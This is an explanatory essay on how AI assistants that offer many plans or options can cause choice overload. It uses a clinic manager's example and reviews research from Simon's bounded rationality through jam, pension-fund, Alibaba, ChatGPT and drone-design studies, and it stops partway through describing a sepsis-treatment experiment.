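# How AI assistants that multiply options can overload the people who must choose

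## The decision loop between a person and an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and can often carry out the work too. People ask assistants for plans as well as facts, and an assistant asked for a plan often offers several. Writing ten alternatives takes the software only a little longer than writing one. It can also add a *what-if scenario*, or counterfactual, to each alternative, describing how the outcome would differ if one assumption or action changed. The person who asked must then choose. Psychologists and economists began studying how people choose from large sets long before language models existed. Their central worry is *choice overload*, in which having more options leads people to choose worse, feel less satisfied or put off choosing. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, whether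 or not AI is involved.

The *decision loop* is the cycle in which a person asks, an assistant proposes, the person chooses, the assistant acts, and new proposals follow. For example, a clinic manager might want to cut waiting times.

1. Request: she types a sentence or two about the waiting room and asks what the clinic could change.
2. Generation: the assistant writes 12 plans, among them text-message reminders, an evening session and a nurse at the door who sorts urgent cases from routine ones. To each plan it adds three what-if scenarios, such as what would happen if demand rose by a tenth or a doctor left.
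3. Display: some or all of this text reaches her screen, in some order. The alternatives she sees for this one decision make up her *option set*.
4. Evaluation: she reads, checks the plans against what she knows of the clinic, and compares them.
5. Choice: she picks a plan, merges two, or puts the matter off.
6. Execution: the assistant acts on her choice, for instance by rewriting the appointment calendar and drafting a notice to staff.
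7. New proposals: the change raises further questions (which patients should get reminders, and how many days ahead?), and the assistant comes back with options for each. She is evaluating again, whether or not she asked for more.

Older accounts of decision-making have much the same shape. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) describes the model of Simon, an American social scientist, as having four phases: intelligence (finding out what needs deciding), design, choice and review. In a 1971 discussion excerpted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), the political scientist Karl Deutsch described attention as a cycle in which a person notices something, tracks it, interprets it, decides on a response, carries it out and learns from the result. An AI assistant takes over design but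 leaves most of the choosing to the person.

At the clinic, she has 12 plans and 36 scenarios to read, or 48 items. At two minutes an item, reading them takes 96 minutes of her morning, before she compares any plans. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n plans, so 12 plans give her 66 pairs to compare. A thirteenth plan, with its three scenarios, would add eight minutes of reading and 12 new pairs.

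She may not need all 66 comparisons. If she can always say which of two plans is better, and her answers never contradict one another, she can go down the list, keeping the better plan each time, and finish after 11. But one plan may save more waiting time, another may cost less, and a third may be easier on the nurses. If she hasn't decided how much of one benefit she would give up for another, she can get stuck on a single pair, and her final choice may depend on which plan she started with.

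### Cheap proposals, costly evaluation

Doubling the list to 24 plans would take the assistant a little more computing time and the manager another 96 minutes. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) argues that producing plausible content now takes no effort but checking whether it is true still takes a lot, so people must choose what to inspect with their limited attention. "No effort" is an exaggeration, but the difference doesn't matter to the person reading. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) uses the term "consumption bottleneck" for how far a team's pace of evaluation lags behind the AI's pace of output.

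Evaluation doesn't speed up along with generation, partly because much of what the manager needs to know is not in the text. She has to know whether the receptionist would stay until eight, whether her patients read text messages, and whether the estimate of minutes saved assumes a clinic like hers. Polished writing can make evaluation harder by hiding how rough an idea is, which would be easier to see in a colleague's rough note. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, warn that fluent AI writing can inflate the scores people give to an idea, whatever its quality.

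Evaluating options may also come to take less time and effort. Hill (2026) considers this possibility in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, prompted by a commercial model that makes quick, structured decisions for other software to use. Hill separates four activities that people tend to lump together. Prediction is working out what is likely to happen, and evaluation is assessing how something performs against a criterion. Judgement is deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation is deciding whether those grounds are good enough to commit an organisation to act. These activities need not all become easier together. A second model could score all 12 plans for expense and expected minutes saved before the manager had finished the first page, but somebody would still have to decide whether shorter waits justify more evening work for the nurses, and to answer for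 the decision.

Easier evaluation could even lengthen her reading. In one of Hill's examples, an organisation assesses a proposal against twenty criteria where it used to apply three. If the assistant prints all twenty scores beside each plan, she has more to read, unless the scores let her skip most of the plans. Hill presents the growth of machine evaluation as a hypothesis that depends on certain conditions, so for now a designer can't assume that the bottleneck will clear by itself.

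### Simon on choosing with a limited mind

Simon's (1978) Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, lists what the classical model of rational choice requires. The chooser must know all the alternatives and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. She must also be certain how she values those consequences, now and in the future, and have one consistent measure for comparing them, however different they are. People nearly always fall short of these requirements, and Simon uses the term *bounded rationality* for how they decide when they do.

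An AI assistant meets some of these demands better than others. It supplies many alternatives, and its what-if scenarios help the manager estimate the consequences, though each scenario is a guess. The last two demands concern what she values. More plans don't help her decide what she values, and they give her more chances to notice that she hasn't decided.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which Simon published in the 1950s, had already proposed a way out. It distinguishes the alternatives objectively open to a person from the smaller set the person considers, and replaces the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. In its example, a house seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The acceptable price is an *aspiration level*, and choosing this way is *satisficing*. It also works when several values have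 no common denominator. Someone weighing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept the first job that meets all three.

The clinic manager could do the same. She might want a plan that cuts the average wait by at least ten minutes, stays within this year's budget and needs no weekend shifts. She reads down the list and stops at the first plan that meets all three conditions. If that is the fourth plan, she has read 16 items in 32 minutes and skipped the other 32. Simon thought this approach could reduce the work enormously. He estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position in chess allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Looking for a good move instead of the best one let him examine fewer than a hundred of them.

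When a person satisfices, the result depends on the order in which they see the options, since a better plan in ninth place goes unread if an earlier one is good enough. Simon's house seller considers offers in the order they arrive from the market, but in the decision loop the assistant, or whoever configured it, sets the order.

Aspiration levels also change. Simon held that they rise when good alternatives are easy to find and fall when such alternatives are scarce. If so, an assistant that always has another decent plan ready may raise the manager's standard about as fast as it meets it. The effort of searching used to give people a reason to stop, but when an assistant can generate plans so easily, the manager's main remaining reason to stop is the effort of reading them.

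Reading takes attention, which Simon discussed in another essay in 1971. Conversable Economist (2015) quotes it at length. Simon wrote that information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden of information therefore falls on whoever receives it. One passage that Caulfield picks out describes a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without asking whether the officials, including the minister, could read at the new speed.

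The same essay offers a test that still works for judging an assistant. An information system reduces the demands on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more of the information people used to receive than it puts out. The clinic's assistant may have searched a year of appointment records, but if nobody at the clinic was reading those records, the search saved no one any attention, and the manager now has 48 new items to consider. Ward (2023) similarly argues, in *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, that people who build decision support mistakenly treat AI's power to process information as a reason to give decision-makers more courses of action, when an intelligent system ought to protect scarce human attention.

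### Three different loads

How much is too much depends on the person's *decision capacity*, the number of options or decisions she can weigh properly with the time and attention she has. Suppose the manager has 24 minutes before her next meeting. At two minutes an item, she can read all 12 plans without their scenarios, or three plans with all their scenarios. Both take the same time to read, but they are difficult in different ways.

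Twelve bare plans put her at risk of choice overload, which comes from the number of options. Its signs include putting off the decision and lower satisfaction. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, also list regret, lower confidence and a greater likelihood of switching. Satisfaction may rise with the first few options and then fall, forming an inverted U. The *turning point* is the number of options beyond which adding another does net harm.

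Even a short list of three plans, each in full detail, can cause *information overload*, in which people make worse decisions because there is more information about the options than they can process. Misuraca and colleagues likewise treat the number of options separately from the number of attributes that describe each one. Other writers don't make this distinction. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, uses "information overload" for both numerous alternatives and overly detailed outputs. The distinction matters to designers because cutting twelve plans to three won't help a manager who is lost in the assumptions behind those three. Nor will hiding the assumptions help if the manager's difficulty is choosing among twelve headlines.

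A third load builds up over a day, even when every list is short and every item clear. Suppose the manager picks text-message reminders, and the assistant then comes back with twenty small questions about wording, timing and exceptions. At two minutes each, they take 40 minutes, scattered between other work. Someone who inspects one screen at a time will miss this load. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, calls the number of small decisions in a task its "decision density" and lists a rise in it as a form of cognitive overload.

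A *default* is what happens if the person does nothing. The clinic already has one. If the manager closes the window without choosing, the old timetable stays and patients go on waiting. Putting off a choice therefore has its own drawbacks, but designers can change what it leads to. A *reversible default* is one that people can undo.

*Coherent choice* depends on the person's own priorities, not on the length or order of the list or on irrelevant additions to it. Suppose the manager prefers reminders to an evening session. The assistant then adds a second evening session, plainly worse than the first, and she switches to the first session. Her choice is not coherent, because nothing about reminders or the first session has changed. A coherent chooser may still change her mind if she learns something from the new option, for example that the building must close at seven, and any test of coherence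 has to allow for this.

### The case for the long list

There are serious arguments for offering more options. A longer list is more likely to contain the plan that suits this particular clinic, and economists have made the same point about shops since the 1950s. De Freitas and colleagues add that the search for ideas is a search for outliers, because one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. If the best of the 12 plans saves each patient two minutes more than the best of the first three, and the clinic sees a hundred patients a day, patients gain 200 minutes on the first day alone, while the manager spends 96 minutes once. Seeing alternatives may also keep her from simply accepting the machine's first answer. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) makes that case for tasks with high stakes, many criteria and a strong dependence on the user's situation, while granting that extra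 alternatives add to mental load.

A manager can also always stop reading. One who receives twelve plans and reads only three seems no worse off than one who received only three. This argument has a formal version, which holds under certain conditions. Simon had some sympathy with it. He thought that common sense protects people from the worst of their information environment, and he passed on his father's rule, never to sign in the presence of a salesman, as a way for people to give themselves time to think.

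But it is hard to get both benefits that this defence promises. A long list is useful because it may contain an exceptional plan, but if that plan is ninth, the manager who stops after three never sees it. If she skims all 12, she meets a problem that De Freitas and colleagues describe: evaluators faced with many ideas tend to take shortcuts, and those shortcuts disfavour novel ideas, which are much of the reason for asking for a long list. A good ranking would solve this by moving the ninth plan to the top, so the case for the long list depends on whether the assistant's ranking reflects what she cares about.

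## Judging when a longer list makes people choose worse

In classical economic models, adding an option to a list can't leave anyone worse off, because people can ignore it. Choice overload would contradict this. Researchers have tested it mostly with jam, chocolates, consumer goods and savings plans, using lists made without AI. Their results conflict, and much of the debate since 2010 has been about how to interpret the disagreement.

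### Jam, chocolates and pension funds

Modern interest in the subject dates from three experiments that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In the best known, they set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in a Californian gourmet grocery that stocked more than 300 kinds. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. *How Much Choice is Too Much?* (Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang, 2003) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one, but only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Per hundred passers-by, that is about 12 sales from the small display and 2 from the large one.

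In one experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates and tasted the one they had picked. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but they also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six. When the researchers offered to pay them in either money or a box of chocolates, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from six. Another experiment is the closest to the clinic's situation, since it measured the work people did after choosing. People wrote worse essays when they had more topics to pick from.

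Iyengar and Lepper deliberately used unfamiliar jams and chocolates. A shopper who already loves raspberry jam can find it among 24 jars and ignore the rest, so researchers can't learn about overload from that choice. The results therefore apply to people without a favourite.

Whether to join a 401(k) retirement plan is a more important choice than which jam to buy. These plans let American employees put part of their pay, before tax, into investment funds from a menu their employer offers. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues analysed the 2001 records of 793,794 employees in 647 plans, with menus of 2 to 59 funds. After adjusting for pay, age, sex, length of service, neighbourhood wealth, employer contributions and other factors, they found that participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds. On their fitted curve, 75% of employees took part when the plan had two funds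 and about 60% when it had 59.

Nobody assigned the menus at random, though, so employers with long menus may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. Few plans offered more than 30 funds, so there is little data on the longest menus. Still, the study covers more people than the jam experiment did, and it examines a decision that people have good reason to take seriously.

Employees who did join a plan seem to have dealt with long menus by ignoring most of the funds. Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, examined the records of over half a million participants and found that they typically used three or four funds, whether the plan offered 4 or 59. Defenders of long lists would predict roughly this result. If long menus did harm, at least some of it fell on people who never joined.

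A long list can also change what people pick. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which the largest set held eleven gambles on the toss of a die. Ten paid a range of amounts, and the last paid either ten dollars or nothing. The all-or-nothing gamble was easier to understand but riskier, and people were more likely to choose it from the large set than from a smaller one. By analogy, a manager with 12 plans might settle on the one that is easiest to grasp. Checking only whether she had made a decision would miss this effect.

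### A mean effect near zero

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes three failed attempts to replicate the earlier results. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upmarket German supermarket and found no sign of overload. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large assortments of exotic chocolates, and an attempt with jelly beans also failed. The new studies differed from the originals in small ways, such as country and procedure. But if differences that small can remove the effect, a designer can hardly count on it occurring among an AI assistant's users.

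The three then pooled every experiment they could find, published or not. Their meta-analysis covered 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. The short lists averaged seven options and the long ones 34. They put the results on one scale using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive *d* meant worse results with the longer list. The original jam study had a *d* of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88. The average over all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

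An average of zero could mean that list length never matters, or that large harms and benefits cancel out. The results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.66 and 0.70. A longer list would then do substantial harm in some settings and about as much good in others. But this spread depends heavily on a few studies. When the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared and the average stayed at zero.

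Differences between the studies explained some of the variation. People with expertise or clear preferences gained from longer lists, and the overload effect for them was 0.50 lower, other things equal. Journal articles reported effects 0.27 higher than unpublished manuscripts, which suggests that editors or authors favoured positive findings. Later studies also found less overload than earlier ones.

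Consumer-choice researchers Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman published a critical comment in the same issue of the journal. They objected mainly that the average combines unlike results. One of Chernev's own experiments, with 4 or 16 chocolates, illustrates this. Among people who had an ideal chocolate in mind, *d* was −0.36, so the longer list helped, while among those who didn't, *d* was 0.72. The average of the two, 0.18, describes neither group. Chernev and his colleagues also objected to the search for conditions that would always produce overload, and argued that the lack of a steady trend across studies doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

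Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered by running the numbers again. Without the conditions in which people had prior preferences or were short of time, the average rose to 0.04. After they took out five more conditions that critics might question, it reached 0.07. Leaving out their own studies as well as those with preferences, expertise or time pressure gave 0.14, and the confidence interval still included zero. (They had originally left out the conditions with preferences and time pressure, they add, and put them in because the journal's reviewers, one of them an author of the comment, asked for them.)

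Their best point is that overload didn't appear reliably even though participants in 58 of the 63 conditions had no strong preferences to begin with. Knowing what you want seems to protect you from overload, but lacking strong preferences isn't enough to cause it. They also warned that no experiment could count against choice overload if its defenders can keep adding requirements for it after the fact.

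In 2015, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published their own meta-analysis, covering 99 effects from 21 articles. They sorted possible *moderators* (factors that strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect) into four groups: the difficulty of the task, the complexity of the set of options, the chooser's uncertainty about their preferences, and the chooser's goal. After accounting for these moderators, they found that overload was real.

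The two camps asked different questions. Scheibehenne and colleagues asked how a longer list affects people's choices on average, and the best answer is still "not much". Chernev and his co-authors asked whether the circumstances predict when a longer list helps or hurts, and to some extent they do. The second question is more useful for designing an assistant, because a designer can often find out who is choosing and how much time they have. The average result is a good reply to anyone who says that people can't cope with more than some fixed number of options.

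### A turning point that moves

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the conflict between the experiments is itself evidence for overload. They start from two opposing forces. More options bring a better chance of a good match, and they also bring more effort and regret. If the benefit of *n* options is *an*^α and the burden is *cn*^γ, with γ larger than α, satisfaction is

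*an*^α − *cn*^γ

This gives the inverted U, with its turning point where one more option adds as much burden as benefit:

*n** = (α*a* / γ*c*)^(1/(γ − α))

In one of their examples, *n* options bring a benefit of 0.5*n*^1.2 and a burden of 0.05*n*², so satisfaction, the benefit minus the burden, peaks at 9.4 options. Raising the first coefficient to 0.65 and the second to 0.0524 moves the peak to 12.3. The numbers are invented, but they show how a change in circumstances can move the peak.

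A typical overload experiment compares only two list lengths, which is too few to show whether more options help up to a point and then hurt. If 16 options work better than 4 in one experiment and worse in another, there are at least three possible explanations. There may be no turning point, and longer lists may be better for some people and worse for others. Everyone may have the same turning point, but some people may care more about list length. Or the turning point may differ between groups.

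Zhang and Xu proposed looking at how much experiments disagree at different list lengths. Suppose satisfaction changes by one point for each added option, or by two points for people who care twice as much. The table shows how much each group's satisfaction changes when the list grows by four options.

| How the two groups differ | From 2 to 6 options | From 9 to 13 options | From 20 to 24 options |
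|---|---|---|---|
| No turning point: one group likes more, the other likes less | +4 and −4 | +4 and −4 | +4 and −4 |
| Both turn at 11, but one group cares twice as much | +4 and +8 | 0 and 0 | −4 and −8 |
| One group turns at 8, the other at 14 | +4 and +4 | −4 and +4 | −4 and −4 |

The last row is the only one where the groups disagree most about lists of middling length. Both groups want more options when lists are very short and fewer when they are very long. They disagree about lengths that are too long for one group but too short for the other.

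Zhang and Xu proved a more general version of this for a family of curves, then tested the method on simulated experiments. In 16,000 runs without a turning point, the method never reported a moving one. When the turning point stayed fixed and only the steepness changed, the method wrongly reported movement in fewer than 1% of runs on average. When the turning point did move, the method detected it in about 94% of runs.

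Then they applied it to the data from the 2015 meta-analysis, leaving out three articles that had asked people only whether they preferred a small or a large assortment. They labeled each experiment with the average of its two list lengths, so a comparison of 4 with 16 counted as 10. They also divided each experiment's effect by the difference between the two lengths, since a bigger difference should have a bigger effect. The results differed most from one another at averages of 10 to 12, and much less at 5 and at 20, which matches the pattern in the last row of the table.

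This argument depends on which list lengths researchers happened to test. Chernev's comparison of 4 chocolates with 16 has an average length of 10, where the disagreement peaks, and it contrasts two groups whose results point in opposite directions. Zhang and Xu cite the view that researchers designed many of these experiments to show such a reversal. If most experiments of that kind used mid-length lists, the results would disagree most in the middle even if no turning point existed. The pattern survived when Zhang and Xu removed the studies one at a time, and when they didn't adjust for the difference in length, but neither check rules out the influence of a whole cluster of similar designs. The height of the peak also depends on how the studies are grouped. With the narrowest grouping, the disagreement at 12 was about twice that at any other length, and with wider groupings it dropped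 by roughly half.

Scheibehenne and colleagues also looked for a turning point by fitting one curve to all 63 conditions, but it explained only 2% of the variation. This is evidence against a turning point that everybody shares, but little evidence against turning points that vary from person to person, because a single curve would blur them together.

The peak at 10 to 12 marks where results flip most easily, and it isn't a recommended list length either. The method can't measure how far any particular circumstance moves the turning point. Zhang and Xu also looked at data from another experiment, in which 611 people chose from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates on a shopping page. Satisfaction was highest between 24 and 50, but the differences were small enough that the original researchers couldn't rule out chance.

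### The Alibaba experiment

In the largest experiment, the turning point was two options. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which was run with the Chinese shopping company Alibaba in 2020. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, customers who asked a seller about a product and didn't buy it within five minutes got an automated message. The researchers varied whether the message showed that product alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones chosen by an algorithm. More than 1.6 million people saw one of these messages over two months.

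Customers were more likely to click and to buy when the message showed two products than when it showed one, three or four. Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of the fall in purchases when the message showed more than two to people who never clicked on anything, and so never compared the products in detail. At the clinic, the equivalent would be a manager who sees 12 headings, decides to look at them later and never does.

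The fall was steeper for expensive items than for cheaper ones, and steeper for beauty products, electronics, food and drink than for clothes. It was also steeper during the working week than at weekends. The researchers suspect the cause is anticipated regret. They think people who see more products worry more about picking the wrong one, but don't have time for the longer search that would ease that worry.

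Random assignment and a large sample make this much stronger evidence than the pension records. But these customers had already found a product they liked enough to ask about, and a message then interrupted them, whereas someone who asks an assistant for plans wants to see them. Long and colleagues measured purchases, which matter to Alibaba, but a shopper who decides not to buy may be no worse off. Two options were best for that message by that measure, but there is no reason to expect the same number to be best at the clinic.

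The measure of success matters just as much in *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), a study of 3.4 million recommendations to readers of research papers. The more articles the library recommended at once, the smaller the share that readers clicked, which the researchers took as a hint that readers quickly feel overloaded. Yet ten recommendations drew twice as many clicks as one, even though each article was clicked only a fifth as often on average. Ten therefore looks better than one if the aim is to help people find something to read.

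### Too few options

*Choice deprivation* is having fewer options than one wants or needs. It has attracted less attention than overload, perhaps because people expected it. The Alibaba customers who saw one product bought less than those who saw two, and library readers who saw one article opened less than those who saw ten. Scheibehenne and colleagues review studies of retailers that cut the number of items they stocked. Sales sometimes rose, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

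Their data also include experiments in which people chose a charity. In one comparison, a list of 30 charities did better than a list of 2, with a *d* of −0.31, and in another, a list of 40 did about as well as a list of 5. Each comparison involved about 60 people, so chance could explain the first result. Still, it makes sense that going from two options to several may help a good deal, while going from several to dozens may make little difference.

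Seeing many options together also gives people a better sense of what is available and how good it tends to be, as Scheibehenne and colleagues point out. A manager who sees a single plan that cuts waiting by ten minutes can't tell whether that is impressive. She can if she also sees five others that save between two and five minutes. With an AI assistant, too few options are also harder to notice than too many. She will know that 12 plans are more than she has time for that morning, but if the assistant shows her three, she can't tell whether a better one existed.

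### A checklist for the clinic

No study gives a number that suits every list, but a designer can check the four moderators from the 2015 meta-analysis before making a list longer. The experiments below come from Scheibehenne and colleagues' data, and a positive *d* again means that the longer list did worse.

1. How difficult is the task? Time is the plainest part of this. In one experiment with 6 or 30 chocolates, *d* was 1.21 for people whom the researchers rushed and 0.08 for people who could take their time. There were only about twenty people in each group, so the exact size means little. The amount of detail matters as well. With 6 or 30 pencils, *d* was −0.12 when the researchers described each pencil by one attribute and 0.81 when they used six. People also did worse with many options when they knew that they would have to justify their choice. The manager has 24 minutes for 96 minutes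 of reading, each plan comes with three scenarios, and she'll have to explain her decision to the nurses. All of that argues for a shorter list, or for more time.

2. How complex is the set? A list is easy, however long, if one option beats the others on everything that matters. It gets hard when each option is good at something different, as the clinic's plans are, and every further plan of this kind adds more awkward comparisons. Twelve versions of the reminder plan, differing only in how many days ahead the message goes out, would be far easier to handle. So a designer should look at how the options differ before counting them. (Sorting them into categories can help too.)

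3. How sure is the person of what she wants? This moderator has the best support. Chernev found the same reversal in three experiments, and in a study with 5 or 50 coffees, *d* was 0.64 for people unfamiliar with the choice and 0.09 for people who knew what they liked. It is also the only one of the four for which Zhang and Xu found a clear sign of a moving turning point. If the manager has already set minimum requirements for waiting time, budget and shifts, she can go through a long list quickly. If she has only asked what the clinic could change, she can't. The assistant could ask for her minimum requirements before it writes any plans.

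4. Is she choosing or looking around? Zhang and Xu expect list length to matter less to people who are browsing, since they have less to gain from a good match and less to fear from a bad one. The evidence here is the thinnest. Nearly all the studies of goals asked people which assortment they preferred, and after Zhang and Xu left those out, only two results remained, too few to test. The idea is plausible all the same. If the manager wants to know what other clinics do before next year's budget talks, 12 plans may be welcome. If the appointment calendar has to change by noon, they probably aren't.

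On the morning in question, the manager is short of time, the plans are hard to compare and she has to choose one, all of which favour a short list. If she has set her three minimum requirements, though, she may cope with more plans than a colleague who hasn't. There is no formula for combining these factors, and the experiments rarely tested more than one moderator at a time. These conditions can also change for the same person asking the same question. On a quiet Friday afternoon, with no decision due until the following month, the same 12 plans might do her no harm.

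## Checking whether AI-made options overload people

A shop offers every shopper the same jams, but an AI assistant can fit its options to the person who asked. That might make a long list easier to use than an equally long shelf of jam. The list might also be harder to use, because a shopper can dismiss most jars at a glance, while 12 fluently written plans may all look worth reading. Researchers have begun to test AI-made options directly, some by asking people how they felt about a list and others by checking what people chose from it. The two approaches give different impressions of long lists.

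### Sixty songs from ChatGPT

*Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable results for long lists. Its five online studies took place in February and March 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The participants were American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first study, 265 people imagined asking ChatGPT for the most popular songs, then saw a screenshot of its answer, which listed 3, 10, 20 or 30 songs. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.32 with 3 songs to 4.86 with 30. Chance could explain the overall differences among the four groups, but a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result. If length made no difference, a trend at least this strong would appear about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.033).

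The second study had 315 participants and lists of 3, 30 or 60 songs. Satisfaction rose again, from 4.74 to 5.17. Intention to buy a song rose from 3.32 to 3.83, still below the middle of the scale. Participants also rated the number of songs on a scale where 4 meant optimal and 7 meant too many. The 60-song list averaged 5.41, so they thought it was longer than they needed, but they were still happier with 60 songs than with 3.

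Kim and colleagues then compared ChatGPT with a human adviser. They asked 440 people to imagine planning a trip to Kyoto and getting a list of 3, 20 or 70 places to see, either from ChatGPT or from a friend who knew the city. With ChatGPT's lists, the intention to visit rose steadily with length, from 4.84 to 5.28. With the friend's, it was 5.64 for 3 places, 5.80 for 20 and 5.24 for 70. This difference in the effect of length is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). ChatGPT's list of 70 still produced no more intention to visit than the friend's list of 70, and less than the friend's list of 3. People may tolerate long lists from a machine, as the researchers argue, but the figures fit equally well with another explanation, that a friend's advice loses its advantage when the friend hasn't narrowed down the options.

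The fourth study compared ChatGPT with an online travel agency, using 210 people and lists of 10 or 60 places. Satisfaction with the agency's list was 5.13 for 10 places and 4.04 for 60, a Cohen's *d* of about 0.6, which is a little smaller than the effect in the original jam study. Satisfaction with ChatGPT's list was nearly the same at both lengths (5.00 and 4.96).

In the last study, 251 people chose a source of advice for a trip. Some wanted to know about up to 5 places, and others about up to 50. In the first group, 7% chose ChatGPT and 81% chose a friend. In the second, 15% chose ChatGPT and 69% chose a friend. Most people in both groups chose a friend, which contradicts the "general preference for ChatGPT" described in the paper's abstract.

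Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation for the results: people see ChatGPT's answers as tailored to their request, and therefore as more accurate. In the song studies, people who saw longer lists tended to rate them as more accurate, and higher accuracy ratings went with higher satisfaction. But the participants hadn't typed a request, and everyone in a group saw the same screenshot. Their ratings also measured only how accurate the list seemed to them.

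### Liking a list and choosing from it

People in these studies rated a list, which takes only a glance, and didn't have to pick a song or visit a temple. Choice overload is supposed to set in when people compare the items and commit to one. In the older chocolate experiment, people who chose from the longer list enjoyed choosing more but liked their chocolate less.

The study's travel scenario also suited long lists. A visitor to Kyoto can see ten places in a few days, so choosing one doesn't rule out the rest, and a longer list is more likely to include something appealing. The clinic manager, however, has to choose one timetable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that imagined scenarios may miss much of what happens when people actually use such a system, and they call for field studies.

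The ChatGPT studies are good evidence that people aren't put off by seeing 60 items on a screen. To find out whether people choose well from a long list, researchers need a task in which some answers are better than others.

### Picking the best of 16 drones

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) gave such a task to 156 students at an American university. Of these, 29 were drone hobbyists and the rest came from an engineering design course. Each student worked on three problems, one with 2 AI-generated drone designs, one with 8 and one with 16. In one problem, the students needed a wildfire-monitoring drone that could hover for a long time, climb fast and carry at least 10 kilograms of equipment.

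The students chose a design for each problem using 3D pictures, using performance figures from a simulator, and using both together. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it matched the design with the best overall score, which gave equal weight to hovering time, maximum lift, carrying capacity and cost.

| What the students saw | Correct with 2 designs | Correct with 8 designs | Correct with 16 designs |
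|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 96.9% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Figures and pictures | 63.8% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| Pictures only | 10.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Random picking, for comparison | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

When people had only figures to go on, nearly everyone found the better of two designs, but fewer than half found the best of 8 or 16. Xu and colleagues think the larger sets exceeded what people can hold in mind, and recommend that design tools show fewer options at a time.

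Part of the fall is expected, since a random pick would be the best design 1 time in 2 with 2 designs but only 1 time in 16 with 16. Compared with random picking, students with figures did about twice as well with 2 designs and more than six times as well with 16, so they hadn't given up on the longer list.

A more serious difficulty is that the sets differed in how hard the choice was, as well as in the number of options. In the set of two, the better drone hovered twice as long as the other, lifted nearly twice as much and cost $187 less, so anyone who read the figures could see which to take. In the set of eight, one design hovered two seconds longer than the best one and cost $372 less, but lifted only a quarter as much. About 24% of the students who saw only figures chose it. In the set of 16, the best design cost $1,584, and another 24% preferred one that cost $646, hovered nearly as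 long and lifted far less. Only the two larger sets required trade-offs, and the students might have found a pair that required them difficult too. Xu and colleagues say that they did not set out to vary the number of options and that another study should.

The researchers' scoring could also count a sensible choice as wrong if a student cared more about cost than about lift. They adopted this scoring method only after collecting the data. The results for 8 and 16 designs had looked drastically different under their first method, but not under this one.

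The display made more difference than the step from 8 designs to 16. Doubling the list lowered performance by about six percentage points when people saw only figures, while adding pictures to the figures lowered it by at least 17 points in every problem. Of the 155 people who had picked the better of two drones from the figures alone, 55 switched to the other when they also saw pictures, apparently because the better one looked odd. They may have had reasons that the simulator couldn't capture, such as ease of repair. A designer who cut the clinic's 12 plans to 8 but added a persuasive picture to each might leave the manager worse off.

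### One treatment or several

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to make such decisions. Each physician read four to six difficult cases drawn from real patients and, for each case, picked one of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing any AI advice, and the researchers called the top-rated ones optimal.

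The AI system looked up the 100 past patients most similar to the one in question and estimated the risk of death under 12 of the treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of three displays:

- Recommended Treatment showed the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk.
- Options to Consider showed the two or three treatments with the lowest risk.
- Options to Avoid showed the one to three treatments with the highest risk.

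For one case, chosen at random, each physician had no advice at all.

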